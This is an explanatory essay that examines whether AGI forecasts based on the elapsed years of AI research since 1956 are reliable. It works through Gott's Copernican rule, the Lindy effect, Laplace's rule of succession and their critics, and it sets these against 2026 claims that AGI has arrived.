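# Are Timeline Estimates of AGI Based on Elapsed Decades of AI Research Reliable?

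## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Researchers have pursued it for about seventy years, and many people use that length of time to predict when they will succeed. The everyday argument is that the field of AI began in 1956 and AGI has not arrived, so it is probably decades away. An elapsed-time estimate is a forecast like this one, whose main input is how long people have tried to build AGI.

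The argument needs four premises: a year from which to count the research effort, the time elapsed since then, the fact that AGI has not arrived, and a rule for turning these into a date. People usually state only two or three of them, and they tend to leave out the rule. Seventy years without success could mean that AGI is very far off, that success is unlikely in any single year but possible in each, or, if researchers have been closing in on the goal all along, that little work remains. The elapsed time alone gives no reason to prefer one of these readings.

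### Why the count usually starts in 1956

The date 1956 refers to a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for a two-month study by ten men. It started from the assumption that people could, at least in theory, describe learning and all other parts of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them. Wikipedia's article *Dartmouth workshop* credits the proposal with introducing the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy and his colleagues wanted machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems only people could then solve, and improve themselves, an aim already close to what people now call AGI.

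*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is the most detailed attempt to forecast AGI from the history of efforts to build it. Davidson also dates the field to Dartmouth and says AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. The definition of AGI above follows his almost word for word.

Still, 1956 is only a conventional starting point. McCarthy and colleagues cited earlier work on networks of artificial neurons, and a forecaster who counted from that work, or from some later turning point, would get a different elapsed time. They also judged that weak hardware was a smaller obstacle than the lack of good programs. If they were right, it makes sense to count years of human thought, but if hardware was the main obstacle, elapsed time is a poor measure of how hard anyone had tried.

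### Whether AGI has arrived

The premise that AGI has not arrived used to be accepted as fact. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, instead expects AGI within two to three years and understands it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

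Part of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is less demanding than one that covers virtually any cognitive task, but more demanding in requiring systems to "outperform" humans rather than do "as well as" them. It also doesn't mention cost. Brockman does not seem to rely on the charter's definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

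Researchers who used the term before the companies did are no closer to agreement. Musser interviewed several of them for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, argues that today's systems do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet to learn. Bach's objection would matter little under Davidson's definition, which allows a system to learn inefficiently as long as its work ends up costing no more than a person's. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term AGI, had been using Astra and found that it only did faster what Goertzel could already do alone.

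The elapsed-time argument depends on how AGI is defined. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. If they were right, the effort that began in 1956 succeeded within 67 years, and anyone who reasoned in 2022 that a 66-year-old effort probably had another 66 years to go was badly wrong. Definitions also affect forecasts among people who agree that AGI has not yet arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the middle estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues do not think definitions explain all the disagreement, since people with similar training still reach very different conclusions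 from the same data.

The dispute is easy to understand given what AI could do by December 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped produce during ten days in November, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects test results for Astra. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a program in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. It took fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels.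 It scored lower on practical work, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test for programs that carry out tasks on their own.

None of these numbers settles whether AGI has arrived. The AGI Society finds no generally accepted empirical test for it, and warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Its example is a solution that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society published its comparison. If AGI has to handle virtually any cognitive task, at a cost the percentages do not measure, the evidence still suggests that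 it has not arrived, though this is no longer obvious.

An elapsed-time estimate makes almost no use of such evidence. To illustrate this, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began and has since received one message a year, stating how many researchers and how much computing power the field had and whether AGI existed yet. This person has never heard of the Riemann proof or of chess programs. Davidson asks what probability of AGI by a given year would be reasonable for them, and offers the answer as a starting point that anyone with knowledge of actual AI systems should revise up or down. People who make the everyday argument tend to treat it as the final estimate.

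### Four terms from probability

Careful forecasters usually spread probability over many years instead of naming a single one. The median is the date that divides this probability in half. A median of 2040 for AGI means that AGI is as likely to arrive by the end of 2040 as after it. It could arrive much later, perhaps a century later, and 2040 need not be the most likely year.

A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before considering a piece of evidence. A doctor who sees a coughing patient in January thinks flu is fairly likely before running any test. The test result then changes that probability, but the new probability still depends partly on the original one. In an elapsed-time estimate, the evidence is the failure to build AGI so far, so the prior is what it would have been sensible to believe in 1956.

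The annual chance is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Suppose an old boiler has a 5% chance of breaking down each winter if it has survived until then. Its chance of lasting ten winters is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, and by the end of the fourteenth winter it is more likely than not to have broken down. Similarly, a small annual chance of AGI can put the median arrival date well within a working life. This calculation assumes that the annual chance stays constant, which is doubtful for boilers and more doubtful for AGI because the money and computing power behind AI have grown so fast.

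A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the current one to supply a base rate, which is how often or how quickly something usually happens. Davidson imagines someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for about another month. The guess is silly because everyone knows that buildings, the obvious reference class, typically stand for many years. AGI has no reference class that fits it as well, and forecasters who choose different classes can get very different base rates.

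### Four inferences from the same seventy years

The simplest way to estimate when AGI will arrive uses only how long people have been trying to build it, counting from 1956. If 2026 is an ordinary moment in that search, neither unusually early nor unusually late, there is an even chance that more than half of the search is over. That means an even chance that AGI arrives within another seventy years, so the median estimate is 2096. The method is attractive because it requires no knowledge of computers, but the example of the month-old building shows the risk of ignoring other evidence.

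One can also treat each year since 1956 as a failed attempt and ask what seventy failures imply about the annual chance of success, assuming it is constant. If that chance were 20%, a run of seventy failures would occur about once in six million tries, so the record all but rules out a chance that high. At 1%, the run would occur about half the time, and at 0.1%, about 93% of the time. The record therefore does little to separate 1% from 0.1%, even though the median wait is about 69 years at 1% and nearly 700 at 0.1%. The choice between them depends mostly on the prior. The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting by years gives equal weight to 1956, when the plan was for ten men to work for one summer, and to 2026, when OpenAI released a model that, as Fried reports, it had trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors.

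A third way of reasoning starts from how far AI has come. Someone who believes that seventy years have brought AI halfway to AGI, and that the average speed will hold, should expect AGI to take another seventy. Someone who believes AI has come nine tenths of the way should expect about eight more years. Davidson's isolated forecaster could not estimate the share of the distance covered, because that requires judging what AI systems can do. This inference is a hybrid because it combines that judgement with elapsed time, which it uses only to calculate the average speed. Most of the disagreement about it concerns the share.

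Another argument is that new predictions of AGI deserve doubt because the dates in earlier predictions have passed. In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues expected only "a significant advance" on one or more of their problems in a summer, so it is not an example of a failed AGI prediction. Past misses are a reason to give less weight to certain forecasters, but they do not provide a date for AGI. Someone who discounts a prediction of 2030 because of them falls back on whatever they believed before hearing it.

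People often mix these inferences in conversation. Someone who says "they have been promising this since the fifties" may mean that the problem is hard, that the people making the promises are unreliable, or both. It helps to separate the claims because evidence against one may not refute another. Proof that most of the work toward AGI is done would not make the failed forecasts correct. Nor can we tell how much work remains by counting those failures.

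### What would make such an estimate reliable

"Reliable" can mean that a forecast passes three tests, though it may pass one and fail another. The word can't mean "has a good record on AGI", because nobody can yet judge a forecast of AGI right or wrong to everyone's satisfaction.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. A rule that turns elapsed time into a date is easier to test than most methods, because we can apply it to other long-unsolved problems and count how often it would have been right.

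Informativeness is how much a forecast narrows the range of likely dates, and a perfectly calibrated forecast can still be almost uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Similarly, suppose that half of all long searches end before their age doubles. Someone who then gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2096 is applying a calibrated rule, but the forecast allows for AGI next year or in 2500, so a student choosing a career learns very little from it. Conversely, someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in March 2031 has narrowed the range to a single month but is very probably wrong.

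The remaining test is stability. A good forecast changes when the evidence changes, but it should not change much when the forecaster changes an input that no evidence settles. Expert surveys can fail this test. Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a survey question can shift experts' dates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of AGI stays the same. (The gap between 2047 and 2116 is not an example of this instability, because the experts were dating two different events.) Elapsed-time estimates also depend on inputs that evidence doesn't settle. The rule that gave a median of 2096 with a start date of 1956 gives 2066 with a start date of 1986. Counting failed years also requires the forecaster to choose what to treat as an attempt and how likely success looked before the first one.

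## Predicting the remaining time from the present age alone

The even chance of AGI by 2096 comes from a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Gott thought of the rule in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall as a tourist. The Wall was then eight years old. He had no reason to think that he had come especially early or late in its history, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being somewhere in the middle half. If he was at the start of the middle half, the Wall would last another three times its present age. If he was at the end of the middle half, it would last another third of its present age. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

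The Copernican principle in Gott's title is the assumption that we do not occupy a special position unless there is evidence that we do. Gott applied it to moments rather than to places, as astronomers usually do.

### Gott's rule, step by step

Suppose a process has lasted *p* years and will last another *f* years. The share of its life that has passed is *r* = *p*/(*p* + *f*). Gott assumes the present is a random moment in that life, so every value of *r* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

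The remaining time is at least *Y* times the present age when the total life is at least (1 + *Y*) × *p*, which means *r* is at most 1/(1 + *Y*). Since all values of *r* are equally likely, the chance of this is 1/(1 + *Y*), or one half when *Y* = 1. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) gives the chance that the remaining time lies between *a* and *b* times the present age as 1/(*a* + 1) − 1/(*b* + 1), which is the difference between two such chances. Gott's favourite range, from 1/39 to 39 times the present age, has a probability of 39/40 − 1/40, or 95%.

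In 2026 AI research is 70 years old, so the median remaining time is also 70 years. The 50% interval runs from about 23 to 210 years (2049 to 2236), and the 95% interval from about 1.8 to 2,730 years (late 2027 to 4756). The chance that the search ends within the next *x* years is *x*/(70 + *x*), which is 12.5% for ten years, 30% for thirty and 59% for a century.

These are the chances that the search for AGI ends for any reason, including a government ban or a war that destroys the industry funding it. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore a little below 12.5%, though most people who use the rule ignore the difference.

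### Why good calibration comes cheaply

A forecast whose 95% interval ends in the forty-eighth century is not very informative, but the rule seems to do much better on calibration. Gott tried it on the 44 plays running on and off Broadway on the day his article appeared. Toby Ord (2023) reports in *The Lindy Effect* that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within their 95% intervals. In *Space Longevity*, Gott gives a success rate of 94.55% for the 313 world leaders in power on the same day, assuming that nobody still in office serves past the age of 100.

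The physicist Carlton Caves points out in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that such a success is easy to achieve. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so Gott's 95% interval for its future ran from about 3 to 4,800 years, a range anyone could have guessed without a rule. Caves thinks it is better to check the probabilities the rule gives to very long futures, such as a one-in-five chance that *Nature* will publish for at least another 492 years.

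In one sense, the rule also cannot fail, because half of its median forecasts will be too early and half too late whenever AGI arrives. If someone had applied it to AI every year from 1957 on, the median date would have been 1976 in 1966, 2026 in 1991 and 2094 in 2025. If AGI arrived in 2026, the 34 forecasts before 1991 would all have been too early and the 34 after it would all have been too late. The split would be just as even if AGI arrived in 2126. Ord shows that the same holds for anything with a finite life, including human beings. If we predict once a year that each person will live as long again as they have lived already, half of our predictions will be too short and half too long. Many will also be very wrong, since the rule predicts a few more months of life for a newborn and another seventy years for a pensioner.

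This kind of calibration is guaranteed as an average over forecasts made at every stage of a process. The average does not show how well the rule works for searches that have already lasted seventy years, which is what a forecaster in 2026 needs to know.

Under Gott's rule, each year without AGI makes the median date two years later, whatever else happened in that year. Forecasters who look at AI itself have recently moved their dates earlier. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes a graph of the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website with its own criteria for AGI, in which the expected wait fell from about fifty years to about five within a five-year window. Gott's rule would have lengthened the wait by five years over the same period.

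### The Lindy effect

Gott's rule is one version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have more time remaining. In Nassim Taleb's standard example, a book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives ten more, it can then be expected to last another fifty. The effect does not hold for everything. An adult's expected remaining years shrink with age, and a radioactive atom with a known half-life has the same expected remaining life however long it has existed.

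Gott's version uses a power law called the Pareto distribution. If something has reached age *t*₀, its chance of surviving beyond a later age *t* is (*t*₀/*t*)^α, where α is positive and a larger α makes long survival less likely. Gott's rule sets α to 1, so the chance of surviving beyond three times the present age is one third, and the chance of surviving beyond four times is one quarter. These chances shrink so slowly that the average remaining time is infinite. The rule therefore gives a median date for AGI but no average date.

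The general idea that old things last does not require α to be 1. Ord notes that Taleb and the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the effect, said that the *average* remaining time equals the present age. This makes α equal to 2, and the median remaining time falls to 41% of the present age. For AI research in 2026, the median is then 29 more years, or 2055, and the chance within ten years is 23%. Taleb later proposed a mechanism in which a thing's strength drifts up and down at random until it falls below some fatal level. This makes α one half, which gives a median of 2236 and a ten-year chance of about 6.5%. All three versions use the same seventy years, and an ordinary statement of the Lindy effect does not distinguish between them.

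One response is to represent ignorance by an infinite set of priors instead of a single one, as *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) does. The set contains every prior that decreases as durations grow, whether steeply or gently, and it yields no prediction. On this view, a date like 2096 is precise only because one prior was chosen, and someone who knew nothing would have no grounds for choosing it.

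Ord offers a mechanism by which the search for AGI could follow a power law without AGI becoming any harder to build. Suppose that the annual chance of success is constant but unknown, and that before the search begins every value up to some maximum seems equally likely. Each year of failure counts against the higher values, so the estimated chance falls although the real one stays the same. In the long run this produces a Pareto curve with α equal to 1. Laplace's rule, which treats each year as a separate attempt, leads to the same curve. Under these assumptions, the seventy years without success are evidence of how difficult the problem has always been.

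This mechanism still works if the annual chance rises slowly enough. If the chance grows in proportion to the time spent, α becomes 2 in the long run, which again gives a median of about 2055. But Ord finds that the Lindy effect disappears if the annual chance grows exponentially. This matters for AI because the effort behind it has grown quickly.

### A Pareto forecast made for AGI

In *Predicting AGI* (2013), Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, applied the Pareto distribution to AGI a decade before Ord's paper. They tried to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much more work AGI required, not when AGI would arrive. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), which announced the work, quotes their metaphor of predicting when AI "will start taxiing to the runway" without predicting when it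 will take off.

One of their arguments for the Pareto curve comes from dimensional analysis, which checks whether formulas make sense given the units of their quantities. If a forecaster has only a length of time to work with, the forecast can only be a multiple of that length. They also appealed to Laplace's rule.

A Pareto curve puts much more probability on the next few years than a bell curve with the same median does. For example, a bell curve centred on 2096, with about two thirds of its probability between 2066 and 2126, gives AGI only about a 2% chance of arriving before 2036, compared with 12.5% under Gott's rule. Fallenstein and Mennen therefore thought that people worried about the safety of AGI should put more weight on plans that would produce results soon. This is an unusual use of an elapsed-time estimate, since the everyday version of the argument is usually given as a reason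 to relax.

It is hard to say whether the final stage of work before AGI has begun. Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years sounds as if he can see what work remains. If that stage has begun, forecasters no longer need to predict when it will start and should estimate the remaining work directly. But people with similar access to the evidence still disagree by decades, which suggests that at least some of them do not know how much work is left.

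Even if the remaining time follows a power law, the field's age of seventy years may be irrelevant to it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) derives a Pareto tail for the wait until an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems speed up AI research. The long tail comes from not knowing a rate, as in Ord's mechanism. Assuming an explosion is on its way, the paper calculates a median wait of 17 months and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten years. An intelligence explosion is a different event from AGI, and the calculation depends on a prior chosen for illustration. But the tail has the same exponent as Gott's, and its scale is measured in months because it depends on the current speed of research, not the age of the field.

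### The objection from known time scales

Caves's main objection is that Gott's argument only works for someone who does not know how old the process is. If you pick a dog at random from all the dogs alive in a town, there is an even chance that it is in the first half of its life, however long dogs live. You can't use this to predict how much longer the dog will live, because you don't know its age. Once you learn that the dog is fourteen, your forecast depends on what you already believed about the lifespans of dogs. You rule out every lifespan shorter than fourteen years and scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. This calculation doesn't use the assumption that you met the dog at a random moment.

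In a sequel with the same main title, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves works out which prior would give Gott's numbers for a process of known age. The prior probability of a total duration *T* must be proportional to 1/*T*². This prior contains no typical duration, so it has the same form whether one measures the process in days or in centuries. Caves accepts that someone who can find no time scale in a problem has no better rule than Gott's, but he thinks such problems are rare.

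To challenge Gott's rule, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so Gott should have expected to win $3,000 in total. Gott refused, saying "I don't do bets", and objected that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. When Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs had died.

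The rule has also been applied to waiting for a success, which is closer to the case of AGI. In 1996 Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. By the rule, the team had a 10% chance of winning a title by 2005. Caves calculates that the chance would have been 26% if each of the thirty teams in the league were equally likely to win each year. The White Sox won in 2005. One title proves little, but the comparison shows how much a little background knowledge can change the estimate. Knowing that thirty teams compete for one title a year provides a time scale, which makes the length of the drought much less important.

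In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland (2006) defend the core of Gott's idea. They ask the reader to imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two of them. A sign says that one has been spouting for ten minutes and the other for years. The visitor would be astonished if the older geyser stopped while they watched, but not if the ten-minute one did. So even without data on how long geysers usually last, the visitor should expect the older one to go on for longer. The philosopher Elliott Sober had argued that someone without data should collect some before making a forecast. Monton and Kierland find nothing irrational in that, but they doubt that anyone watching the two geysers could really avoid making a forecast.

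Monton and Kierland also answer Caves on the mathematics. Gott starts from a prior in which the probability of a total duration *T* is proportional to 1/*T*. He then multiplies by another 1/*T*, because any particular age is a smaller part of a longer process, which gives 1/*T*². Caves replies that longer processes are also more likely to be running when someone observes them, which adds a factor of *T* that cancels the second 1/*T*. Monton and Kierland respond that Gott's prior could describe the processes that are running now, in which case it already includes that factor. They admit that rationality does not require either reading of the prior. The remaining disagreement is about which set of processes a person is supposed to be ignorant of.

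In practice, Monton and Kierland disagree with Caves less than the tone of either side suggests. Monton and Kierland think Gott's numbers don't apply to marriages, because we know roughly how long marriages last. They say that a marriage of many years will probably outlast one of a few weeks, but that we should use what we know about marriages to estimate by how much. Caves would agree. Both sides think the exact numbers apply only when the forecaster knows of no relevant time scale.

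### Whether AI research has a time scale

Forecasters have some reason to treat the search for AGI like the geysers. They cannot look up how long a civilization typically takes to build a general intelligence, as they can look up the typical lifespan of a dog. Expert opinion also varies so widely that no time scale seems to be generally accepted.

The rule gives absurd results for the early years of the search. Applied in 1957, it would have given an even chance of AGI by 1958 and a 91% chance by 1967. Nobody should have believed this then, because people already knew that ambitious engineering projects take longer than a year or two. Gott warns against applying the rule to a couple one minute after their wedding, because the guests have come to see the beginning. The same problem applies to AI research in its first years. It is less obvious now that the field is seventy years old, but it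 may remain.

People do not ask about AGI at random times, but more often when AI is improving quickly and companies are talking about success. If such periods are more common near the end of the search for AGI, then so many people asking in 2026 is some evidence that the end is near. That evidence is weaker if every burst of progress since the 1950s has prompted the same question. Monton and Kierland accept that when observers are more likely to come across a process at some stages than at others, the assumption of a random moment fails and the forecast has to change.

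Forecasters also know more about AI research than its age. Caves argues that a forecaster usually learns more from watching a process unfold than from any prior. Anyone who has seen AI systems prove theorems and operate computers has this kind of information, although people disagree about what it implies. Even Davidson's isolated forecaster gets yearly figures for researchers and computing power, and if those are growing at a steady rate, their doubling time is a time scale.

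So Caves's argument seems to apply to AI research. This doesn't tell us the right forecast, and the correction to Gott's rule can be large. For *Nature*, Gott's rule gives an even chance of another 123 years. Caves shows that the chance falls to 13% if the journal faces a constant risk of closing, with an average wait of sixty years. It is about 30% under a compromise in which the risk declines with age but the sixty-year time scale still matters. A human lifetime is a sensible guess at the time scale for a journal, but an AGI forecaster could choose the length of a research career or the doubling time of computing power, and these lead to quite different answers.

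### Counting researchers instead of years

Gott's reasoning also applies to quantities other than time. Ord gives the example of someone who buys an album and treats the purchase as a random one among all the copies that anyone will ever buy. If 10,000 people bought it earlier, there is an even chance that at least another 10,000 will. Similarly, an AI researcher in 2026 could treat a year of her own work as a random one among all the researcher-years that people will put in before AGI arrives. There is then an even chance that the number of researcher-years so far will at least double before AGI.

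Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years would change nothing if the number of researchers had stayed the same since 1956, because doubling the total would take another seventy years. Suppose instead that the number has doubled every ten years and continues to do so. About 92% of the work so far then took place after 1991, and the next ten years will contain as much work as the previous seventy. Whenever AGI arrives, about half of the work that led to it will have taken place in the final decade. A random researcher-year therefore has an even chance of falling within ten years of AGI's arrival, which puts the median at 2036.

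The table applies Gott's rule to both ways of counting. The doubling times are illustrations, and each row assumes steady growth from 1956 onwards.

| What the forecaster samples | Median date | Chance by 2036 | Date with a 97.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 2096 | 12.5% | 4756 |
| Researcher-years, with numbers doubling every 20 years | 2045 | 31% | 2130 |
| Researcher-years, with numbers doubling every 10 years | 2036 | 50% | 2079 |
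| Researcher-years, with numbers doubling every 5 years | 2031 | 75% | 2053 |

Every row uses the same rule and the same date, but sampling years gives an even chance that AGI will come after 2096, while sampling researcher-years, with the number of researchers doubling every ten years, gives less than a 1% chance. A commenter in the online discussion *Greatest Lower Bound for AGI* made this type of argument, combining exponential growth with reasoning from one's own place among observers, and concluded that AGI would arrive by about 2030.

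The number of researchers cannot grow exponentially forever. At one doubling every ten years, the field would need 128 times as many researchers by 2096 as it has now. But the median does not depend much on future growth. If the number doubled every ten years until 2026 and then stayed constant, it would take about 14 years to match all the work done so far, and the median would move only from 2036 to 2040. The 97.5% date would move much further, from 2079 to about 2584.

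The two ways of sampling cannot both be right. In a growing field, if 2026 is a random moment on the calendar, then a researcher working in 2026 is not a random member of the field, and vice versa. The Copernican principle is only the assumption that we are not special, so it does not determine whether to treat the moment or the researcher as random. Calibration does not distinguish the two methods either, because if every researcher who ever worked on AGI predicted that the total effort would double before AGI arrived, about half of the predictions would be too low and half too high, as with the yearly forecasts.

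A forecaster has to choose what to count on other grounds, most naturally a view about what produces progress. If a year of work by a thousand people is more likely to lead to AGI than a year of work by ten, it makes little sense to give the two years equal weight, which favours counting researchers. The same reasoning could equally favour counting computing power, which Davidson's framework, published by Open Philanthropy, considers alongside time and the number of researchers. If additional researchers mostly repeat each other's work, or if progress depends on rare ideas that more people wouldn't find any sooner, calendar years look like the better measure. The age of the field is not evidence for any of these claims about how research works.

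## Treating each year without AGI as a failed attempt

A forecaster can go beyond the age of the field by assuming that each year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The years since 1956 then count as seventy failed trials, which the forecaster uses to estimate the chance that the next one succeeds. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a method for this in the eighteenth century, using sunrises as his example.

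### From sunrises to AGI

Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, he counted 1,826,213 sunrises and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 on the next one. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) points out that Laplace thought someone who understood what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident.

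Laplace treated the probability of an event as itself uncertain. This avoids the extreme estimates that can come from simply dividing the number of successes by the number of trials. That method would make a fourth sunrise certain after three, and AGI impossible after seventy years without it.

Let *p* be the chance that a year of work produces AGI. Laplace starts with a uniform prior, which makes every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of *N* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is close to zero when *p* is large and close to one when *p* is tiny, so each failure moves probability from high values of *p* to low ones. After *N* failures, the probability density at *p* is (*N* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*N*. The average value of *p* is then 1/(*N* + 2), which is the chance that the next year produces AGI.

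The chance that the next *n* trials all fail is the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* under the same curve, which is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *n* + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore *n*/(*N* + *n* + 1).

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the formula for the next trial is easy to remember if you imagine one success and one failure before the count began. After 70 real failures, there are 72 observations, one of them a success.

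Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applied the rule in 2020, after 64 failed years, and gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. In 2026, after 70 failed years, the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance for the next year and a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, for the next ten. The median wait is 71 years, which puts the median date at 2097, one year later than under Gott's rule.

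In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) used an urn to explain the rule to a Stanford student group. Each year that people try to build AGI, God draws a ball from the urn, and if it is white, he gives them AGI. Nobody knows what share of the balls are white. Counting sixty years of attempts, Shlegeris put the chance of AGI at 1 in 62 for the next year and around 40% for the next fifty (the exact formula gives 45%). He thought fewer than ten arguments were as simple and as good.

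Shlegeris eventually raised his estimate of the chance of AGI within fifty years from 40% to about 70%. He estimated that if God draws a ball for each year of a researcher's work, the median wait falls to ten years or less, because so many more people now work on AI. He also thought that about ten times as many talented 18-year-olds were choosing the field as a decade earlier.

Others had used the rule for similar purposes. Fallenstein and Mennen supported their Pareto curve with a version in which the unknown quantity is a continuous rate of success. Ord presented the rule in a seminar at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford as a way to choose a prior for events that have never happened.

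### What the rule implied in 1956

The rule's main fault is that it makes success look far too likely at the start of the search. With no failures yet, *N* is 0 and the chance that the first trial succeeds is one half. Someone who used the rule on the eve of the Dartmouth workshop would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year, a 91% chance within ten, and only a 1 in 71 chance of not arriving within seventy. Gott's rule gives similarly absurd forecasts for the early years, and Davidson rejects Laplace's rule because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

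This problem comes from the uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The prior heavily favors high annual chances of AGI, though it sounds neutral. It gives a 99% probability that the annual chance is above 1%, and only a 0.1% probability that it is below 1 in 1,000. Updating on seventy failures corrects part of this. The probability of an annual chance above 5% falls from 95% to under 3%, but the probability of one below 1 in 1,000 rises only to about 7%.

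The early optimism therefore still affects the forecast today. Under Laplace's rule, the failures since 1956 are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But the difficulty of the task was already a good reason for doubt in 1956, and a forecaster who took it into account then would also have a lower estimate now.

Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* disagrees with this criticism, arguing that the guess that a month-old building will last about another month is silly only because we have seen other buildings. For someone who had never seen one, the guess would be wrong but reasonable, because they would have so little evidence. This is a fair defence of the rule for people who know nothing else, but the Dartmouth researchers had seen plenty of other research projects.

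The statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended a different prior for expressing ignorance, which puts more weight on chances near 0 and near 1, but it does not remove the problem. It also gives the first trial a 50% chance, and Davidson calculates that it would have made AGI 82% likely within the first ten years. After seventy failures it gives a 1 in 142 chance for the next year and about 6% for the next ten, roughly half of Laplace's figures. Martin and colleagues ask why two priors that are both meant to express ignorance should give different answers from the same data. The difference is too small to matter for sunrises, but for AGI, switching from Laplace's prior to Jeffreys's moves the median date from 2097 to 2237.

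Both priors also assume that success is possible. They give no probability to *p* being exactly zero, so the chance of eventual success is always 100%. When an audience member asked how the argument would differ for anything else, Shlegeris gave the example of summoning a demon next year, which he said people had been trying to do for about 5,000 years. The rule gives a 1 in 5,002 chance of success next year, but an even chance within the next 5,001 years. This fault matters less for AGI, because human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible.

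### Years, months or decades

AI research has no natural unit for a trial, unlike Laplace's example, in which the sun rises once a day. The choice of unit had a large effect on the early forecasts. Davidson shows that the rule would have given an 83% chance of AGI in the first ten years with two-year trials, and 99% with monthly trials. Shorter trials raise the early forecasts because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whether it lasts a day or thirty years.

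Someone at Shlegeris's talk raised this objection, saying that God might as well draw a ball every second. Shlegeris replied that shorter steps make each draw less likely to succeed but allow more draws in a year, so the forecast approaches a limit. This is a good answer for forecasts made today, but not for those made in 1956, as the table shows.

| Length of one trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of AGI by 2026, as seen from 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2026 |
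|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 87.5% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83% | 97.2% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 98.6% | 12.3% |
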